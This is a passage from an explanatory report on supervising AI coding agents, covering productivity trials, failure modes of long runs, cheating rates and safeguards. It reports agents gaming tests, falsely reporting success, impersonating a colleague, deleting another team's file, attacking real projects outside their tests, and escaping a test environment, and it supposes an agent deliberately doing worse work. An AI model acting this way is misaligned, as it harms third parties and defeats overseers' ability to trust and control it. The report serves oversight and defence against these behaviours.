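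Longer unattended runs therefore help only if the attention each task needs grows more slowly than the running time. In the example, checking time grows in proportion to task length, so fan-out could not rise much above two even if the agent never failed. Someone who wants to run ten agents needs quicker checks and fewer failures more than longer runs.

The design of the software also matters. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) studied how a robot's autonomy and its interface together determine what an operator can do with the free time. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes an experiment with a tool for supervising several coding agents at once. With the tool, participants ran 3.25 agents in parallel, about one more than without it, and completed more work in less time, but they did not report feeling significantly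 more in control. Most had little experience of running agents in parallel, so practised users might manage more.

### How people delegate in practice

Most stretches of agent work are far shorter than the agents' horizons. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between late 2025 and early 2026, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat.

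There is little point in running several agents when turns last 45 seconds. If a user takes three minutes to read the result and write the next instruction, fan-out is only 1.25. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* is consistent with this. It found that 84% of users never ran more than two agents at once in a month of Claude Code data, though some may also have been running other companies' agents, which the data would not show.

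Anthropic compared the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with the nearly five-hour horizon that METR had measured for Claude Opus 4.5. It concluded that people give agents less autonomy than the agents can handle, but warned that the two figures aren't directly comparable. They may not conflict, since an agent that works seven times as fast as a person would need only about 43 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours. Stronger evidence for Anthropic's conclusion is that the longest turns grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. This suggests that the growth came partly from users learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, rather than from better models alone.

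Users supervise differently as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. Experienced users more often let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, which saves attention only if they notice problems in time.

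Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. A better briefing could have prevented some of these stops. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

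All these figures predate the current models, and usage has grown since. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

### What the productivity trials found

Time savings are hard to measure because nobody sees how long the same person would have taken without AI. METR tried to solve this with a randomised trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

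The delegation rule may explain this result. These developers knew their projects well, so they could do the tasks quickly by hand, but they still had to brief the AI and check its work. The models were also much weaker than today's, and a single trial may not be typical. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumes that the effect of AI varies between studies as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, tasks in a repeat with the same models could have taken anywhere from 55% less time to almost three times as long.

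METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval that also included zero.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the real speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put more people off. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and then found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

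Developers seem to have some idea of where AI will help. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the second trial and found an average speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks they kept out of the trial were the ones with the largest expected gains, the trial missed much of the benefit of choosing tasks well.

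People's own estimates are higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026), which summarises the survey, is sceptical that the effect is this large. The survey asked about speed separately from value, which METR defines as what workers, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. The difference matters because AI changes which tasks people choose. Someone who builds a dashboard in two hours instead of twenty has worked ten times as fast. But if the dashboard was worth only three hours of their time, the benefit is one hour, not eighteen.

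Estimates based on records of agents' work can exaggerate the gains in the same way. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff, how long an experienced engineer would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as people actually spent. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit and believes the true productivity gains were substantially lower.

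The newest trial avoids the problem of task choice by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

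This pilot used one task, which suits agents because a computer can measure the result. It compares two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI. But it does measure how much human time a better agent saves when a person is working with it, which is what a delegator cares about. An agent's time horizon can't show that, because METR measures it with no human help.

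### More code for the same reviewers

Even if agents save developers time, a company benefits only if the rest of the organisation can use the resulting work. A study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set out to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44. He and colleagues' more cautious estimate attributes a 1.5-fold increase to AI. Most of that gain came gradually, as developers used the tools more. The pull requests were also larger, so developers weren't meeting the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant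 12% in older ones. Newer repositories use more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

Reviewing did not keep up. The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to deal with. The company responded mainly by automating reviews:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
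| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

In terms of the delegation rule, the company reduced the effort it spent on checking and accepted the risk of missing more failures. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there is no sign so far of a sudden drop in quality. But this measure would not capture undiscovered security flaws or code that is becoming harder to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI, so its gains are probably larger than most companies could expect.

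Maintainers elsewhere describe similar pressure. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. When someone sends an agent's work to a colleague unchecked, the colleague has to check it instead, and may need longer because they know less about the request.

The further the work has to go before it reaches users, the smaller the gain. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents was:

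| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases | 1.3-fold |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the changes, decide what to include and prepare the release, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time needed for a release. If agents make it ten times as fast, the team can produce about 1.6 times as many releases, and if writing code took no time at all, only about 1.7 times as many.

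Thomas Kwa makes a similar adjustment in METR's *Notes*. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that an individual researcher's productivity more than doubled, a much smaller gain than the eightfold increase in code.

The number of releases isn't a perfect measure of output either, since each release may now contain more. So Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need longer to find an audience. In an article by MIT Sloan, Demirer advises companies to look at where people spend too much of their time and whether AI can help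 there. For a team with a long queue of unreviewed code, that may mean having agents write less new code and help more with testing and review.

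## How long unattended runs fail, and how to supervise them

When an agent works unattended, mistakes can go unnoticed until it stops. If it misreads a file in the first ten minutes and then works for three hours, the user gets three hours of work built on the misreading. A supervisor therefore needs to know the usual ways that long runs go wrong and how to recognize them.

### Common failures

| Failure | What happens | How it shows |
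|---|---|---|
| Early mistake carried forward | The agent puts a wrong assumption into its plan and builds on it | Later steps fit together but don't fit the request |
| Lost state or instructions | The agent loses track of what it has done or of a condition in the request | It redoes finished work or breaks a rule it followed earlier |
| Repeated failing actions | The agent tries the same thing again with small changes | Cost and running time rise while the files stay the same |
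| Stopping early with a false report of success | The agent gives up or skips a check and reports that the work is complete | The report mentions tests or searches that don't appear in the log |
| Reward hacking | The agent satisfies the test without doing the task | The work passes the test but fails on a new example |
| Irreversible actions outside the task | The agent deletes, sends, pays for or changes something nobody mentioned | Another person or team often notices first |

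These failures often occur together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test in which models ran a simulated vending business. Every model went off course in some runs after misreading a delivery schedule, forgetting an order or getting stuck in a loop.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. Of these, 17% describe destructive actions and 6% describe reward hacking. In about four out of five reports, the user suffered no real damage or could recover the loss, but 3.4% describe irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the reports, and a language model sorted them into categories. People rarely post about runs that went well, so the figures don't measure how often runs fail.

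### One run from start to finish

Wang and colleagues trace an agent's run in a simulated software company. The agent had to use the company's chat system to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

The agent had an administrator's login for the chat. It opened the page for managing users and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the staff directory. It then sent its question to a different colleague, with Alex's name at the top. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and the account still had the wrong name.

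The agent's screen twice showed that something was wrong, but the agent never flagged a problem or changed course. A benchmark would count this run as a failure, the same as a run in which the agent couldn't find Alex and said so. The two runs are very different for the company, because only the first leaves an account that someone has to repair.

### Where errors enter

Wang and colleagues then studied 95 other failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. They used a language model, Claude, to read each log in full and record the earliest mistake that led to the failure. In the main collection of 88 runs, the median mistake came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. If an eight-hour run followed this pattern, the mistake would come after about an hour and a half and show more than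 five hours later. The runs in the study were much shorter, typically 9 steps in one system and 33 in another. Wang and colleagues also cite *Failure as a Process* (2026), which covers 1,794 runs by coding agents and likewise found that first errors came early and symptoms much later.

People had already labelled the decisive mistake in each of those 88 runs. In 37 of them, Claude found an earlier one, usually a wrong assumption in the plan or the list of known facts, which the agent then acted on at the labelled step. A supervisor who reads a log backwards from the failure may therefore stop too soon and fix the wrong step.

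In 42% of the 95 runs, the first mistake was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it had never done. Some agents gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success anyway. In another 11%, an agent misread or ignored an observation.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances to them were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

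Noticing a problem didn't help much either. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully corrected the mistake. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the false assumption, so it got stuck again in a slightly different way.

Some false answers came from the scaffold rather than from an agent. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, so anyone who read only the answer would have blamed the agents.

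These findings have limits. Wang and colleagues report checking Claude's work by hand only for the 11 runs in which it placed the first mistake later than the human label. Deciding what kind of mistake came first was the hardest part of the job. The study also includes only failed runs, and successful runs may contain just as many early mistakes that the agents then fixed.

### From GPT-4 to o1

For their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues read the transcripts of failed runs by two models that are now long out of date, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1. They put each failure into one category:

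| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The share of failures in which the model repeated failed actions fell from 39% to 6%. Kwa and colleagues saw this as an improvement in how models adapt to mistakes, and thought tool use and logical reasoning had also improved greatly. However, premature abandonment doubled, to half of o1's failures.

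The doubling doesn't mean o1 gave up more often. The table shows shares of failures, so when one kind nearly disappears, the others must take up a larger share. o1 was also failing at harder tasks, and with about 30 transcripts per model, part of the doubling could be chance. The comparison does show that an agent can stop making an obvious mistake, such as repeating a broken command, while still making a less visible one. A user can spot a loop by glancing at the log, but has to inspect the work to find out that an agent stopped too early.

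Both models still struggled when they had no feedback on whether they were on the right track, or when they had to go looking for information, and unattended work often involves both.

### Why steps and hours are poor guides to risk

Only two of the 98 actions in the run with the renamed account changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. The 81 turns it spent waiting only wasted some computing. An agent that spends eight hours speeding up a program on an isolated copy can waste much more computing. It can't damage anyone else's work, though, whereas an agent that can delete shared files might do so in its first minute.

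A high step count may also just mean that the agent is having trouble. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Some very long runs consist of simple decisions, as in the vending test, where runs could exceed 20 million tokens.

The time horizon and the hazard rate both describe whether an agent completes a task, so a harmless failure counts the same as one that loses a customer. Measuring task length in human time doesn't change this. A supervisor learns more by counting the actions that affect something outside the workspace and asking how hard each would be to reverse.

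Suppose one agent makes 500 edits to a private copy of a program, while another makes ten edits and then emails two customers. If each action has a 1% chance of being wrong, the first agent will make about five mistakes, and the user can discard them all. The second has about a 2% chance of sending at least one bad email, which nobody can take back. If a bad email would do serious harm, the shorter run needs closer supervision.

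Wang and colleagues' data can't show how common such harm is, because in 92 of their 95 failed runs no action touched a shared or outside system.

### Cheating rates

A success rate also doesn't show how an agent reached its result. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published figures on how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, from a test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at each variant. Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scoring program, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using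 and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

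With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% probably means little, but the difference between 4% and 50% is large enough to affect the choice of model. Even when the rate is low, the chance of at least one cheat grows with the number of tasks. If a user leaves an agent twenty tasks overnight, and they offer as much opportunity to cheat as Gray Swan's scenarios do, that chance is about 15% at a rate of 0.8%, 57% at 4.1% and 81% at 8%. Ordinary tasks may offer less opportunity.

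Cheating does the most damage when it looks like success. Suppose an agent honestly completes 50 of 100 tasks and passes the tests on another 8 by cheating. A user who relies on the tests sees 58 successes, of which about one in seven is false. METR has people review suspicious runs before it calculates a horizon, but most users have no such review.

### Conduct that a success rate hides

*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in July 2026, some Anthropic and OpenAI models went beyond the UK AI Security Institute's tests of their hacking abilities and attacked "real people and organizations". Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the models' cybersecurity safeguards off. It says no harm resulted.

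InternetUA reports a similar incident, also in July, in which a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together, making some of their edits under the name of one of its administrators. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human motives to software. Motive matters less to a supervisor than access, and in all three cases the agents reached systems that their task did not require.

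A success rate could also hide that an agent is doing worse work than it can. Suppose an agent completes 60% of a set of coding tasks, but only 40% of equally long and hard tasks when the request states a different purpose, and its reports don't mention the difference. The time horizon would not predict this gap, and a user who saw the agent fail would probably assume the task was too difficult. To find the gap, the user would have to compare the agent's results on matched tasks with different stated purposes.

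### What a supervisor can do

For each failed run, Wang and colleagues also recorded which safeguards would have seen the mistake and been able to act on it:

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agent didn't use | 74% |
| A written agreement on the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking the agent's assumptions against the actual files or services | 43% |
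| A rule that ends runs that are making no progress | 40% |
| A recorded source for every fact the agent stores | 38% |
| Review by a person | 33% |
| Rules that block certain actions during the run | 32% |
| Tests of the result | 21% |

These shares are judgments based on reading the logs. Nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place, and because every run in the sample had failed, the study doesn't measure false alarms. A judge that rejected all work would catch every failure in the sample, but it would be useless because it would also reject good work. The low figure for human review depends on assumptions about what a reviewer would look at, so it is not a good argument for dropping human review.

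Checkpoints, where the agent pauses for someone to look at its work, are the most direct way to catch an early mistake. Mistakes tend to happen early, so the first checkpoint should come when the agent has written a plan and listed its assumptions but not yet built on them. Each checkpoint takes someone's attention, and the agent may sit idle until they respond. In the earlier example of a four-hour task, each extra percentage point of success saves an average of 2.4 minutes, so a five-minute look at the plan has to raise the chance of success by just over two points to save as much time as it takes. On a one-hour task, it would have to raise it by more than eight.

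A reversible workspace is a copy of the files or database that the agent can change freely. The changes reach the real version only when someone accepts them. Setting up a realistic copy takes work, and some problems appear only in the live system. Restoring an earlier copy also often doesn't fix a failed run. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would have made the same mistake. In those runs, the supervisor has to correct the fault before restarting the agents.

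Restoring a copy can't recall an email or a payment either, and if the restored agent has no record of sending it, it may send it again. Ordinary software can label a request so that the receiving system ignores repeats, but an agent writes each request anew, so a repeat may differ slightly and go through.

Limiting permissions prevents such actions. The agent looking for Alex Turner needed to read the staff directory and send messages, but it could also rename accounts. Without that permission, it might still have failed, but it would have left no account to repair. The drawback of strict limits is that the agent stops whenever it needs something it isn't allowed to do. In the earlier example, one person could keep six agents busy, each working for 50 minutes and then needing 10 minutes of attention. If each agent also asks for approval five times, and each request takes two minutes, that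 number falls to three and a half. Approvals take much less time if the agent can act freely inside its workspace and asks only before it affects something outside. In the traced run, that would have meant two requests in 98 actions.

Independent tests, which the agent did not write and cannot see or change, make cheating harder. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Hidden tests add to the work of checking, because someone has to write them and keep them out of the agent's reach, and they catch only the problems their author thought of.

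Supervisors of several agents also have to deal with cheating that spreads from one agent to another. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents still copied a cheat that was marked as rejected, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were later given a different problem with an empty record, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. It therefore seems wise to delete a cheat from the shared record rather than just reject it, and to replace the agents that have seen it, although the new agents will lack any useful context the old ones had.

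Finally, someone needs a clear right to stop the run. An employee who sees an agent emailing the wrong clients shouldn't have to find out who started it and ask permission. Automatic limits on time, spending and repeated actions can also stop some failing runs. A rule that stopped any run after ten turns without progress would have ended the wait for Alex Turner about 70 turns sooner, though the account would still have had the wrong name. Such a rule will sometimes end a run that was about to succeed. Stopping can also do damage if the agent is halfway through converting a database, so the supervisor should decide beforehand where the agent can safely stop and who will clean up.

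### Unattended ability as a marker of risk

Evaluators also measure what agents can do alone in order to judge how dangerous they might be. Kwa and colleagues open their paper with the worry that capable AI could develop weapons by itself, or copy itself and adapt outside human control. These are long, complicated projects, so an AI that can't complete long projects without help probably can't do them either, even if it tried. Many leading developers have committed to basing their safeguards partly on such measurements.

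Evaluators also watch whether models can automate AI research, because this could speed up the arrival of more capable systems. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and summarised its observations as of 23 September. It considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought this unlikely.

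METR did the work under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. For a broader picture, METR refers readers to its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information.

The evidence behind these judgments has changed quickly. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and could still estimate a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* explains that this range was already at the limit of METR's method. In June, METR could not set an upper limit for Mythos 5 and said it would need more hard tasks to do so from testing alone. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and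 used only a few tests of its own. As agents become too capable for the existing tests, outside evaluators depend more on what the developer chooses to tell them.

A horizon shorter than the time a dangerous project would take is also less reassuring than it used to be. The best horizon was one hour in March 2025 and had to double more than seven times to reach a working month, but it is now 27 hours and has to double fewer than three times. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time left has shrunk from over two years to about nine months, which is little time to test a model, release it and prepare safeguards for its successor.

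An agent can sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon. If METR's curve holds for month-long tasks, with β at 0.8, an agent with a one-hour horizon completes them less than 2% of the time, while one with a 27-hour horizon completes them about 19% of the time. A manager would consider 19% far too unreliable, but it may be enough for someone who can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed. The figure is a rough extrapolation from software tasks, and agents often fail the same task every time, but evaluators can no longer treat the chance of success as negligible.

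Some harmful acts don't take long. Submitting malicious code to a stranger's project takes a person far less than a month, so the limit on an agent's time horizon doesn't protect against it. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, while describing its models' effect on the pace of its own research as in line with current trends.
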